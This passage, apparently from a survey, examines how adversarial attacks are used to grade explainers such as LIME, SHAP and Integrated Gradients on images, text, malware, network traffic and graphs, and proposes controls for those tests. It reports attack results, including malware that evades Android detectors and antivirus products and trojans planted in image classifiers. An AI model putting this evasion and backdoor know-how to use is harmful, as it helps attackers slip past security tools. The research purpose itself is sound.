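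Tsigos and colleagues argue that the explanation and the evaluation don't overlap, because one attack changes every pixel and the other changes only the top segments. But both attacks use the same algorithm, step size and detector, and both try to make the fake look real. A linear model shows how closely they are related. If the detector's "fake" score is $w \cdot x + b$ and the attack has moved every pixel by $\eta$ in the harmful direction, the two versions of LIME measure these effects when they replace a segment $S$:

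$$\text{average colour } \mu:\; \sum_{i \in S} w_i (x_i - \mu) \qquad\qquad \text{attacked segment}:\; \eta \sum_{i \in S} |w_i|$$

The ordinary version of LIME measures a segment's contribution relative to a baseline of $\mu$. The adversarial version measures how far an attack on that segment can lower the score, which is what the grading attack exploits. Much of LIME's gain could therefore come from measuring sensitivity instead of contribution.

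The gain is good evidence that the new version finds segments through which this detector is easy to attack, but much weaker evidence that it better identifies what made the detector classify the image as fake. The more natural images may also have contributed to the gain, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the shared attack. The losses for RISE and SOBOL show that using an attack inside the explainer doesn't guarantee a better score.

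Tsigos and colleagues also compared the explanations by eye on one fake of each type, and judged that the new versions usually marked the manipulated area more accurately. Four images are a very small sample, and a detector need not rely on the whole manipulated area. The new version of LIME is also slower, taking 20.8 seconds per image instead of 4.4.

### Grading with a held-out attack or an independent test

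A held-out attack is one that played no part in producing the explanations. For the deepfake explainers, it could be PGD on the detector's raw scores, or a random search that keeps only changes that help the attack. If LIME's gain disappeared, the two NES attacks must have shared a quirk of their search. If the gain remained, that explanation would be less likely, but any held-out attack would still share the goal of finding small harmful changes, and that shared goal seems to have been the larger advantage for Greedy-AS.

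An independent test has to measure something other than attack success. Each fake in this dataset comes from a real video, so the experimenter could copy the top-ranked segments from the matching real frame into the fake and check whether the detector then classifies it as real. The control would use random segments of the same size, partly because the seams around the pasted segments might affect the detector. If the new version of LIME also did better on this test, the result would be far more convincing, because neither the pasted content nor the choice of test would come from an attack.

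It also makes sense to include the attack itself as one of the explainers. The experimenter runs a single $L_2$ attack on the whole image and ranks the features by how much the attack changed them. By the argument from EVA, this ranking should be close to the best possible on Robustness-$S_r$, at least where the model is nearly linear. A new explainer that scores no better than this ranking may still be useful, but its score is no reason to prefer it.

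### When random features do best

He, Chen and colleagues (2023) support the second objection, about unnatural inputs, in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*. They graded ten explainers in three common ways: deleting the top 10 per cent of features in each explanation from the image, pasting those features onto a black image, and pasting them onto an image of another class.

The tests worked well on MNIST. On the more complex CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, they barely distinguished the explainers, and for most explainers, deleting random pixels lowered the model's score more than deleting the explainer's top-ranked pixels. He and colleagues call this random dominance. In one of their examples, which uses a model that detects vulnerabilities in code, deleting 20 per cent of the words lowered the score by about 72 points when the words were selected using the gradient or Integrated Gradients,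 and by 88 points when they were selected at random.

One test of whether unnatural inputs caused random dominance used a detector for out-of-distribution images on CIFAR-10. The detector flagged 10 per cent of the original test images, 64 per cent after deletion, 59 per cent after pasting onto another image, and 99.99 per cent after pasting onto black. These figures make the explanation plausible but don't prove it.

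None of the three tests is an adversarial attack, but He and colleagues extend the criticism to attack-based measures such as Robustness-$S_r$, because nobody can guarantee that perturbed inputs stay within the model's training distribution. They didn't test this. The evidence from attacks is mixed. A random ranking beat three explainers on Hsieh and colleagues' inside score on ImageNet, but it didn't beat Integrated Gradients in Zhang and colleagues' attacks.

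Deleting a patch can confuse a model simply because the result looks strange. Attacks with a small budget are probably less prone to this problem, because the direction of the change matters much more. Suppose a mask covers 2,500 pixels with equal weights in a linear model. If every pixel moves in the harmful direction, the effects add up to 2,500 units, whereas moving each pixel by the same amount in a random direction typically gives a total of only about 50, because the effects mostly cancel.

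An experimenter can check this by replacing the attack with random noise of the same size on the same pixels. If the noise rarely flips the label but the attack often does, unnatural noise alone can't be causing the flips. The experimenter should also run an out-of-distribution detector on the attacked images from each explainer and from the random control. If the detector flags one explainer's images far more often than another's, the comparison may partly reflect how unnatural the images are.

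### Trend-based tests

He and colleagues propose three tests that avoid deleting or attacking features. Each checks whether the explanations change as the model or the input gradually changes. Two use a backdoor, a pattern that makes the model predict a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, the pattern was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the corner, and 5 per cent of the training data contained it.

- The evolving-model-with-backdoor test trains a backdoor into a normal model and saves copies along the way. As the model learns the square, the probability of the chosen class rises. The share of the square that falls within the explanation's top 10 per cent of pixels should rise too.
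- The partial-trigger test uses the finished backdoored model and adds between 10 and 100 per cent of the square to the input. Again, the explanation should cover more of the square as the model's response grows.
- The evolving-model test needs no backdoor. It saves copies of a model during ordinary training and compares changes in the loss with changes in the top-ranked features. As training settles down, so should the explanations.

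In each case, the explainer's grade is the Pearson correlation between the two trends. Integrated Gradients averaged 0.82 over the three tests on MNIST and 0.62 on CIFAR-10. A variant that combines it with squared SmoothGrad scored 0.86 and 0.71, and occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, scored 0.75 and 0.71. LIME and Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs, did worst on Tiny ImageNet. So explainers that looked equally poor on the older tests could get clearly different grades.

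He and colleagues then checked the grades on a classifier that had learned to rely on backgrounds. They trained it on images of aeroplanes in front of coasts and of cats in bedrooms. It scored 90 per cent on the backgrounds alone and 58 per cent on the objects alone. The trend tests rated the combined variant higher than plain Integrated Gradients, and the variant's explanations matched the background much better, with a similarity of 0.81 against 0.25. This supports the tests, though the evidence comes from one model and one pair of explainers.

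An explainer can pass a trend test without finding the right features. In the evolving-model test, an explainer that reversed a good ranking might still stabilize as training progressed, and so score well. The backdoor tests do check location, but only for an artificial trigger, a small and conspicuous square. They can't show whether the explainer finds the subtler features behind an ordinary prediction.

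The tests also don't entirely avoid unfamiliar inputs. The first saved model was never trained on the square, and the partial squares differ from the complete ones used in training. The tests can also give very different results. In the paper's worked examples, the plain gradient has a correlation of 0.979 on the first test and −0.880 on the second. Experimenters should therefore report each test's result as well as the average.

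### Fragile features that the model really uses

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) give the strongest defence of attacks on unnatural inputs in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that adversarial examples exist because models learn non-robust features, patterns that predict the class well in ordinary data but that a small change can destroy or imitate. People can't make sense of these patterns, but training only for accuracy does not discourage a model from using them.

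Their evidence comes from training new models on attacked images. An attack changes a picture of a dog until a model classifies it as a cat, and the experimenter labels it "cat", although a person still sees a dog. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) summarises two versions of this dataset. In one, the attack's target class is random, so only the non-robust features predict the label. In the other, the visible features also predict the label, but they are paired with the wrong classes. A model trained on either dataset can still classify ordinary images to some extent, so the attack must have added patterns that help predict the true classes.

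If this is right, an attacked image can be unnatural and still reveal something about the model's normal behaviour. A heat map that highlights only the dog's muzzle and ears may omit patterns that the model used. An evaluator who dismissed every successful attack outside those areas as an artefact would give an incomplete explanation too high a score.

### How far this defence reaches

The defence is about what models learn in general, but an explanation is about one prediction. Under the theory, as described in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), an attack adds non-robust features from other classes. A successful attack on a patch of grass may therefore show that the model would respond to cat-like patterns there, but not that the grass contained any of the evidence for "dog". The defence supports using attacks to test which regions the model is sensitive to, but not to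 test which regions contributed to its prediction.

The same paper doubts that non-robust features are useful in the way natural ones are. It argues that if they were, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. This is a reasonable standard for a theory of what counts as a feature, but an explanation only has to describe what a particular classifier relies on. If the classifier relies on a fragile pattern, a faithful explanation should include it, even if the pattern would be useless for other kinds of learning.

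An explanation that marks only recognisable parts of an object may also leave out less than the defence suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features look meaningless on their own but are entangled with robust ones. Others are artefacts of the dataset, independent of anything a person would recognise. If a fragile pattern is part of the dog's fur, a heat map that highlights the dog may cover it. An artefact could be anywhere in the image, so a heat map that looks sensible is more likely to miss it.

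Some attacks may not use features of the data at all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of one particular set of weights. They are still properties of the model, so a sensitivity explanation should reflect them. But they are poor evidence about what the model learned from its training data or why it usually classifies dogs correctly.

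One way to investigate why an attack succeeds is to train a second model on the same data, from different random starting weights, and test it on the attacked images. If it makes the same mistakes, the attack probably exploits a pattern in the data that both models learned. If it doesn't, the first model may have a blind spot, but the second might also have learned different patterns or need a larger change. To draw conclusions about learned features, an experimenter could report two success rates, one for all flips and one for flips that also fool the second model. If an explanation is meant only to show the first model's sensitivity, the overall rate is the relevant one.

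## Text, malware, network traffic and graphs

A guided attack on a photograph can nearly always change the pixels that an explanation marks, because a pixel can be made slightly lighter or darker. Other inputs allow far fewer changes. A word has only a few synonyms, a program may stop working if the attacker removes part of it, and the fields of a network record must be consistent with each other. An attack on such inputs can fail because the explanation marked the wrong feature, or because no permitted change to the right feature helped.

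The definition of $D(S)$, the largest drop in the model's lead that an attack can cause through the features in $S$, needs only a small adjustment. If $V$ is the set of permitted inputs,

$$D_V(S) = \max_{z \in V}\,\big[s(x) - s(z)\big], \qquad z_i = x_i \text{ for } i \notin S$$

If $V$ contains no input that differs from $x$ only in feature $i$, an attack on $i$ alone can't lower the lead, however heavily the model relies on that feature.

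### Replacing words with synonyms

An attack on text usually ranks the words by importance, then works down the list, trying replacements for each word. It keeps those that bring the model closer to a wrong answer and stops when the label changes or it reaches its limit on changed words. To preserve the meaning, it takes replacements from a thesaurus or from words with similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and rejects any that change the part of speech or make the new text too different from the original.

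Suppose a classifier labels the review "The plot never drags" as positive, with a lead of 1.2 over "negative". The label flips if the lead falls below zero.

| Word | Lead after deleting it | Permitted synonym | Lead after replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | −2.0 | none | no attack possible |
| drags | 0.3 | lags | 0.9 |
| plot | 1.1 | storyline | −0.1 |

Deleting "never" reverses both the meaning and the label, so it is reasonable for an explainer to rank it first. But "never" has no usable one-word synonym, so a one-word substitution attack guided by this explainer fails. The same attack succeeds with an explainer that ranks "plot" first, because this classifier happens to give "storyline" a low score. The attack measures sensitivity to the available synonyms, which is a poor guide to how much each word contributed.

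*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes a real case of this kind. A classifier correctly labelled an Amazon review as negative, and LIME's top words included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Removing some of these words changed the classifier's answer to "positive", so LIME seems to have been right that they mattered. But the answer stayed the same when the researchers replaced LIME's top words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words. The replacements included "this" for "the" and "n't" for "not". An evaluator who ran only the synonym attack would have counted this review against LIME.

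### What the TOKI attack shows

Tung and colleagues built TOKI, a tool that checks whether the words behind a prediction are related in meaning to the predicted class. It explains predictions on many training texts, then collects a pool of words for each class and records each word's average importance score. The researchers then used these pools in an attack. If a word is related to the predicted class, the attack replaces it with a similar word that has a low score for that class. If the word is unrelated, the attack picks a similar word with a high score for another class.

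They compared this with A2T, an existing attack that takes its synonyms from word embeddings. On the two datasets with simple neural networks, the two attacks had nearly the same success rate. On the other nine, which used transformers, the TOKI attack did better by 2.6 to 17.5 percentage points. These are some of the results:

| Dataset | Success, TOKI | Success, A2T | Words changed, TOKI | Words changed, A2T |
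|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 36.2% | 18.7% | 5.98 | 7.32 |
| IMDB film reviews | 80.0% | 65.0% | 7.47 | 9.79 |
| CAMS (posts on mental health) | 81.2% | 76.5% | 4.81 | 5.50 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 35.1% | 32.5% | 1.89 | 1.92 |
| 20 Newsgroups (simple network) | 45.8% | 45.6% | 21.06 | 21.09 |

According to the paper's text, the TOKI attack changed 0.1 to 1.34 fewer words on the transformer datasets, but the paper's table gives a wider range, from 0.03 on HateXplain to 2.31 on IMDB.

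Both attacks rank the words by the same gradient method and work under the same limits, so the gap in success rate, as much as 17.5 points, comes from the choice of replacements and not from the explanation. Two equally faithful explainers could have success rates that differ by a similar amount just because their top words have different synonyms.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the importance scores helped, because the TOKI attack differs from A2T in both where it gets its candidates and how it chooses among them. A useful control would keep TOKI's word pools and shuffle the scores within them.

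Some replacements change the meaning despite the filters. In a post that the classifier had labelled "medication", the TOKI attack replaced "depression" with "stressors", and the classifier changed its label to "jobs and careers". A person reading the new version might also be less likely to think of medication. Before counting such a flip as a success, an experimenter should check that people would still give the altered text its original label.

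### LIME and WordNet

*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (Chiramal and Soh, 2025) uses LIME to choose which words to replace. The attack tries WordNet synonyms for the most important word, then moves on to more words if one replacement isn't enough. It tests the altered sentences on several substitute models before using them on the target, whose internals the attacker doesn't know.

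The main example is the text "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." Replacing "Poor" in 12 different ways fooled BERT 11 times, Funnel four times, RoBERTa once and DistilBERT never. All four models were given the same replacements, so the success rate depended heavily on the model.

Some of these flips are weak evidence of how important "Poor" was. One listed version only changes it to lowercase "poor" and still fooled one model. Another reads "short stability", which isn't normal English. In a loan application, the attack changed a "poor" credit history to a "short" one, which is a different fact about the applicant. The evidence is a few example texts, and Chiramal and Soh didn't compare LIME with random words or another explainer, so their study can't show that LIME chose well.

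In one example, a rival attack, PWWS, changed "possibility" to "theory" and left "Poor" unchanged. PWWS ranks words by both their importance and the effect of replacing them with their best available synonym. This makes sense for an attacker, but someone evaluating explanations needs to separate the two factors.

Neither study varies only the explainer. To do so, an experimenter would list the permitted replacements for every word before computing any explanation, and then run the same search with each explainer's ranking. Because the lists are finite, the experimenter can try every possible version of a text if few words are marked. With ten replacements per word, two marked words give $11^2 = 121$ versions, including the original, while five give $11^5 = 161{,}051$, which is a lot for one text. If no version flips the label, no attack that replaces those words from the lists can succeed.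 This is an advantage over images, where a failed PGD attack does not prove that every other attack would fail.

### Malware and features that the attacker can only add

Malware detectors often describe a program by a long list of features, such as the permissions it requests. *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, a 2020 paper from the security company Deep Instinct, criticises earlier attacks for choosing and changing features with a single algorithm that treats all features alike. It proposes two stages, one that ranks the features with an explainer and one that makes a suitable change to each. An evaluator can use the same division to find out whether the ranking or the changes caused an attack to fail.

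*Measuring Vulnerabilities of Malware Detectors with Explainability-Guided Evasion Attacks* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested detectors of malicious Android apps. Each feature was 1 if the app had it and 0 if not. The attack could only add features, so that the apps would keep working.

Under this restriction, a correct explanation can be useless for an attack. Suppose a linear detector's malware score is $w \cdot x + b$. The features that made it classify an app as malicious are present and have positive weights, but the attacker can't remove them and can lower the score only by adding absent features with negative weights. If the baseline is an app with no features, Integrated Gradients gives every absent feature an attribution of zero. It can therefore explain the original prediction correctly without identifying any feature that the attack could use.

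SHAP gives scores to absent features. In a linear model with independent features, feature $i$ scores $w_i(x_i - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of apps in the background data that have it. An absent feature with weight −4 that occurs in 1 per cent of these apps scores 0.04, while one with weight −1 that occurs in half of them scores 0.5. SHAP ranks the second much higher, although adding the first would lower the malware score four times as much.

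Sun and colleagues therefore used a measure called Accrued Malicious Magnitude (AMM) instead of using the SHAP values of single apps directly. AMM is the range of a feature's SHAP values over the whole dataset, multiplied by the number of apps for which the value is above that feature's average. In the linear model, the range is $|w_i|$, so AMM is closer to a measure of sensitivity than SHAP is.

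They compared attacks using 75 features chosen by AMM with attacks using 75 chosen by how much their frequency differs between harmless and malicious apps. LightGBM, a detector built from decision trees, recognised 96.87 per cent of the original malware. This fell to 76.88 per cent when the attack used the frequency-based features and 14.36 per cent when it used AMM's. If the apps LightGBM had missed at first stayed missed, the attacks succeeded on about 21 and 85 per cent of the apps it had originally detected.

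The effect on commercial antivirus software was smaller. On average, 33.69 of 60 products flagged an original app, 27.35 flagged it after the frequency-based attack, and 23.31 flagged it after the AMM attack. According to the paper's summary, the AMM attack got past 36.69 products, but 26.31 of those had missed the unmodified app, so the attack accounts for only about ten.

The LightGBM result is good evidence that SHAP values contain information that simple counts miss. But the attack used one list of 75 features for all apps, so it tested a summary of many explanations, not individual ones. Sun and colleagues also tried a ranking by SAGE, which scores each feature by how much it adds to the detector's accuracy. Detection fell below 15 per cent with either AMM or SAGE, although they shared only 26 of their top 75 features. With 75 features, the success rate barely distinguished the two rankings.

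Several of their attacks fell short for reasons that had little to do with the ranking. One attack transferred to another detector less well than the overlap in important features suggested, which the researchers attribute to 26 of a random forest's top 75 features being unchangeable. In another case, an attack using all 75 features lowered an app's raw malware score from 8.20 to 2.44 but did not change its label. The label flipped when the attack used 290 features, so the original budget had been too small for that app.

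Windows programs restrict attackers even more. Sun and colleagues used a dataset with 2,381 features, and earlier work they cite found only 17 that an attacker could change without breaking the program. The top 5 per cent of a ranking contains 119 features. On average, a random ranking would place 0.85 of the 17 changeable features in that group, and about 42 per cent of random rankings would place none there. A fair test on such data has to rank the changeable features separately.

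### EG-Booster and the value of extra search

In *EG-Booster*, Amich and Eshete (2021) turned the guided attack from their earlier malware study into a general tool and tested it on images. They also recommend it for malware detectors, with LIME as the explainer, but report no malware results for it.

EG-Booster starts from the result of an existing attack. It uses SHAP to estimate which pixels pushed the original prediction towards the true class and which pushed it away. It restores the pixels that pushed the prediction away to their original values, unless this would undo a successful change of label. If the label hasn't changed, it further alters the pixels that pushed the prediction towards the true class, within the same perturbation budget.

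On MNIST digits, this raised the success rate by an average of 28.78 percentage points across the attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, the average gain was 6.23 points for an ordinary model and 5.41 for one trained to resist attacks. The boosted attacks also changed 36 to 52 per cent fewer pixels in all the CIFAR-10 experiments.

EG-Booster is designed never to undo a change in the model's prediction, so it can't do worse than the attack it starts from. Even if random signs had replaced those of the SHAP values, the success rate could not have fallen. Amich and Eshete compare each attack with and without the booster, so their results don't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the additional search.

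On the digits, PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget succeeded on 55.09 per cent of images, and the booster raised this to 88.69 per cent. A gradient attack with an $L_2$ budget had succeeded on 99.80 per cent. The paper gives both budgets as 0.3. A change with an $L_2$ norm of at most 0.3 can't move any pixel by more than 0.3, so all of those successes would also fit the $L_\infty$ budget. If the stated budgets are right, PGD missed successful changes for at least 44 per cent of the images, and many kinds of extra search might have found some of them. Running the booster with SHAP's signs shuffled among the pixels would show how much the explanations added.

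### Network records that have to obey protocol rules

A network intrusion detector classifies records of traffic, and many fields in a record depend on each other. The largest packet can't be smaller than the average one, and TCP flags must be zero in traffic that doesn't use TCP. An attack that changes each field separately can easily produce a record that no real connection could generate.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* measures how much this matters. After each unrestricted attack, a repair step corrects the fields that break a rule. At a budget of 0.1, the success rates were:

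| Attack | Unrestricted | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 63.7% | 51.5% |
| PGD | 74.6% | 58.8% |

For at least 15.8 per cent of the attacked records, therefore, PGD produced a flip that the repair reversed. No explainer guided these attacks, but the figures suggest how much unchecked rule violations could inflate the measured success of a guided attack on such data.

Repairing a record after an attack can make the attack fail even when a permitted attack might succeed. Suppose a record gives the smallest packet as 100 bytes, the largest as 900 and the range as 800. An explainer marks the range as important, and an attack raises it to 850. The repair step recalculates the range from the other two fields and restores it to 800, so the attack fails. A search that followed this rule could have raised the largest packet to 950, making a range of 850 valid. The audit leaves such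 a search to future work, so its success rates after repair may well underestimate what permitted attacks could achieve.

Explainers can also break the rules. LIME, for example, may query the detector on impossible records when it varies the input. When the audit used versions of the explainers designed to respect the rules, its measure of faithfulness for LIME changed sign in five of 12 comparisons, and Integrated Gradients dropped from second place to third for the neural network. These versions also use different sampling or baselines, so the rules may not explain the whole change. Still, an explainer may mark a feature because of how the detector treats impossible records, and an attack limited to possible records would then rightly fail.

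### Adding and removing links in a graph

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a graph, such as people or papers, using their own features and those of their neighbours. Explanations of these models often mark the existing links that mattered to a prediction, so an attack guided by the explanation can delete them, but some predictions depend on the absence of links.

*ATEX-CF* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that approves a loan if the applicant's income is above 5 and the applicant has more than three links to other people. Alice has an income of 6 and exactly three links, so the model rejects her. Adding one link would get her approved, but deleting links can only take her further from approval, whichever ones an explainer marks. An evaluation that allowed only deletions would therefore give every explainer a success rate of zero on Alice, and one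 that allowed additions might give very different results.

Their explainer, ATEX-CF, searches for a small set of additions and deletions that flips the prediction. It borrows likely additions from adversarial attacks and minimises

$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{dist}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{plau}}$$

The first term encourages a flip, the second counts the changed links and the third penalises implausible changes. The penalty is a softer constraint than a protocol rule because the search can accept an unlikely link if the other terms improve enough.

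In the example, a link to a billionaire would get Alice her loan but is implausible, while a link to one of her peers is more realistic. Yet one part of the plausibility penalty is lower for the billionaire, because it divides the change in each affected node's number of links by one plus the original number. On the other person's side, a new link adds 0.25 to this part of the penalty for a peer with three links, but only 0.01 for a billionaire with 99. The other part, which measures changes in how closely a node's neighbours are connected to each other, may offset this, depending on the graph and the weights.

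The number of changed links can also mislead. If an average covered only successful flips, a method that could only delete links would fail on Alice, but that failure would not count against its average. Steps to success has the same problem, as described earlier.

### Telling a wrong feature from one that cannot change

The experimenter can start by recording, for each marked feature, whether any permitted change exists at all. This doesn't require the model. Suppose two explainers each mark one word in the same 1,000 reviews:

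| | Reviews where the marked word has a permitted synonym | Flips | Success over all reviews | Success where a synonym exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 400 | 240 | 24% | 60% |
| Explainer B | 800 | 320 | 32% | 40% |

When a synonym exists, A's words flip the label more often than B's. B looks better over all reviews only because its words are easier to replace. The last column still compares A and B on different reviews, so the fairest comparison uses only reviews in which both marked words have a synonym. That subset may be unusual, and the experimenter should report its size.

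A word with more synonyms also gives an attack more chances to succeed. If each synonym had an independent 10 per cent chance of flipping the label, an attack on a word with two synonyms would succeed 19 per cent of the time, and an attack on a word with ten would succeed 65 per cent. The random control should therefore use words with about as many permitted replacements as the marked words. For malware, the control should likewise use random features that the attacker can change.

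Next, the experimenter runs a free attack on the same marked features, without the rules. In text, it may delete the word or replace it with any other. With malware, it can change the numbers that the detector receives, with no need to produce a working program. The free and permitted attacks together narrow down the cause of a failure:

| Free attack on the marked features | Permitted attack on the marked features | Likely explanation |
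|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The features matter and have a permitted change that works |
| Succeeds | Fails | The model is sensitive to the features, but the attack found no permitted change that works |
| Fails, though free attacks on random features often succeed | Fails | The explanation probably marked the wrong features |
| Fails, as do free attacks on random features | Fails | The model is hard to flip at this budget, or the attack is too weak |

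The experimenter must also decide what happens when a marked feature can't be changed. Some attacks, such as AMM, skip it and move to the next feature in the ranking. An attack could then succeed by changing the explainer's tenth-ranked feature after skipping nine, and the success rate would count this the same as success with the first-ranked feature. Counting skipped features toward the budget avoids this. To compare how well explainers order the changeable features, the experimenter can remove the others from every ranking before the attack.

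When only the free attack succeeds, the flip may depend on an input that can't exist. In the packet-size example, the detector might use the range in real traffic, or it might respond only when the range contradicts the other two fields. The experimenter can test this by changing one of those fields and updating the range to match, then making the same change to the field while keeping the range at its old value. The second record is impossible, but comparing the detector's outputs for the two records shows whether the range has an effect of its own.

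## Checking the ranking against known causes, other tests and human use

An explainer can rank first on guided attacks because it describes the model well, or because it happens to suit the attack. To help tell which, researchers can build a known cause into a prediction and see whether the explainer finds it, ask people to use the explanations in a practical task, or apply a different measure of faithfulness.

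### Finding the region that an attack changed

In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) reversed the order of a guided attack. They attacked a chosen region of an image, then explained the resulting wrong prediction and checked whether the explanation marked that region. The region must have caused the change of label, because nothing else in the image had changed.

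They used 112 of their own photographs, to be sure that the classifier, Inception-v3, had not seen them in training. An algorithm divided each photograph into regions, and they used an iterated sign attack to try to make the model classify the photograph as "wolf spider" by changing only one region. They repeated this for up to ten regions per photograph and discarded the failures, which left 608 attacked images. Attacking several regions of the same photograph is a good precaution, because a map that always marks the main object can't match all of them.

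The explainers were the plain gradient, LIME and guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients on the way back through the network. Göpfert and colleagues took LIME's top segments, from one to 20 of them, and the same number of top-ranked pixels from the other two. They measured the overlap between the marked pixels $P$ and the attacked region $C$ with the Jaccard index:

$$J(P,C) = \frac{|P \cap C|}{|P \cup C|}$$

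If each set has 5,000 pixels and they share 2,500, the index is 2,500/7,500, or 0.33.

The paper plots the index for one image and summarises the rest as average ranks, where 1 is best and 3 is worst. LIME averaged 1.36, guided backpropagation 2.06 and the gradient 2.58. If there were no ties, LIME must have come first in 64 to 82 per cent of the comparisons. Göpfert and colleagues describe the index for random pixels as very low but give no figure. If the region and the explanation each cover 10 per cent of the image, random pixels would score about 0.05. The ranks don't show how far each explainer exceeded that score.

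A second measure, which counts the pixels that are in only one of the two sets, gave nearly the same ranks. The three explanations in each comparison are the same size, so both measures depend only on how many pixels each explanation shares with the region, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The test suits LIME in several ways. LIME's segments are solid patches, like the attacked regions, whereas the gradient marks scattered pixels. The researchers also discarded negative gradients to match LIME's treatment of positive and negative evidence. But a negative gradient only means that darkening the pixel would raise the class score, so this step removed pixels to which the model was sensitive. When LIME replaces a segment with its average colour, it also removes the attack's changes there and so measures how much they contributed, whereas the gradient measures what a further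 small change would do.

The gradient's last place is therefore weak evidence that it ranks pixels badly by sensitivity, especially since it did well in the attack tests by Hsieh and colleagues and by Nieradzik and colleagues.

Guided backpropagation's second place is harder to explain. Experiments by Adebayo and colleagues showed that its maps depend very little on the model, so they should be poor at locating what changed the model's answer. Perhaps the attack left fine noise in the region, and guided backpropagation picked it up much as an edge detector would. The paper's only baseline is random pixels, so it can't rule this out.

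### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did include an edge detector when they tested explainers on another kind of known cause in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 backdoors, which they call trojans, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. One backdoor made the network classify any image containing a smiley as a bullfrog.

| Type of trigger | What sets it off | Number | Success rate |
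|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A small picture, such as a smiley, pasted anywhere in the image | 4 | 92–98% |
| Style | A texture, such as jaguar fur, applied to the whole image | 4 | 82–100% |
| Natural feature | An object already in the photograph, such as a fork | 4 | 31–43% |

The researchers planted the patch and style triggers by altering about one in 3,000 training images for each trigger and giving those images the wrong label. For the natural features, they changed only the labels of images that already contained the object. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

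They then gave 16 attribution methods 100 images containing patch triggers and calculated the correlation between each attribution map and the true position of the patch. They did this on the ResNet-50 and on a VGG-19 with the same patch trojans. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two other perturbation methods beat it on average, but not by much. Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP did not beat it on average.

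This is a poor result given that the images contained the trigger, but the score also favours coarse maps. The patch covers 64 by 64 pixels, about 8 per cent of the image. A map that marks a tenth of the patch and nothing outside it has a correlation of only 0.30 with the patch. A map that marks the whole patch and an equal area outside it has a correlation of 0.67, although half of the marked pixels are wrong. Occlusion produces coarse maps, which may partly explain its lead. The network might also need only part of the smiley, in which case a map would not need to mark the rest.

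Occlusion did well, but leave-one-out, a closely related method, did slightly worse than a random ranking on Hsieh and colleagues' inside score for ImageNet. The two kinds of test may disagree, but the experiments used different models and images, so there is good reason to run both tests on the same model.

An experimenter could check the ranking against a known cause by taking images that the model classifies as "bullfrog" because of the smiley and computing each explainer's mask. The experimenter would then measure the share of the mask that lies on the smiley and the success rate of an attack restricted to the mask. If an explainer's masks overlapped little with the smiley but had a high attack success rate, the attacks would be succeeding through pixels that had little to do with the original answer. The backdoor tests of He and colleagues also use planted triggers, but they grade an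 explainer by how its maps change as the trigger takes effect.

### Whether people can discover the triggers

An attribution map can reveal a trigger only if the user already has an image that contains it. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine feature-synthesis tools, which create images from scratch to show what makes a network predict a class. Seven came from earlier work and two were new.

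For each trigger, each tool supplied ten pictures, and people chose the trigger from eight options. The researchers ran ten surveys with 100 participants each, one for each of the nine tools and one that combined all their pictures. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The best tools included three that search for adversarial patches, but no tool led people to the right answer more than half of the time on average. Combining all the tools gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools worked for style triggers.

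The benchmark has only 12 triggers. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, which may make trojans easier to find than ordinary faults. They also caution that a tool that fails on this benchmark may still be useful for other things.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up that invited new tools. People using the best earlier tool had found the right answer 49 per cent of the time. One entry, an improved generator of adversarial patches by Yun and colleagues, beat that record. The competition also asked entrants to identify four secret triggers: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon.

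Both entries that found all four trojans compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, looked for concepts to which the trojaned network was much more sensitive than an ordinary ImageNet model. This is a sensible strategy for the competition, but someone looking for a fault that arose in normal training would not usually have a copy of the model without the fault.

### Using explanations to design new attacks

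The surveys reflect a broader view, which Casper and colleagues share with several earlier researchers, that interpretability tools should help people with useful tasks. Using an explanation to predict how the model will behave on an untried input is harder than producing one that sounds right, and a wrong explanation should usually lead to wrong predictions.

Copy/paste attacks test predictions based on explanations. A person studies an explanation, guesses that an object will mislead the model, and pastes a photograph of that object into another picture. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) used this method to find what could make a ResNet-50 mistake a bee for a fly.

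1. They used an image generator to make adversarial patches that turn "bee" into "fly". Because they changed the generator's internal values instead of single pixels, the patches contained recognisable shapes instead of noise.
2. They looked for shapes that appeared repeatedly and noticed coloured circles.
3. They guessed that a traffic light, which also has coloured circles, would have the same effect.
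4. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light into pictures of bees. In one picture, the model went from 55 per cent confidence in "bee" to 97 per cent in "fly".

In the first step, the attack looks for a change $\delta$ to the generator's internal values that works across many pictures:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\Big[J\big(A(x,\delta,t,l),\, y\big)\Big] + R(\delta)$$

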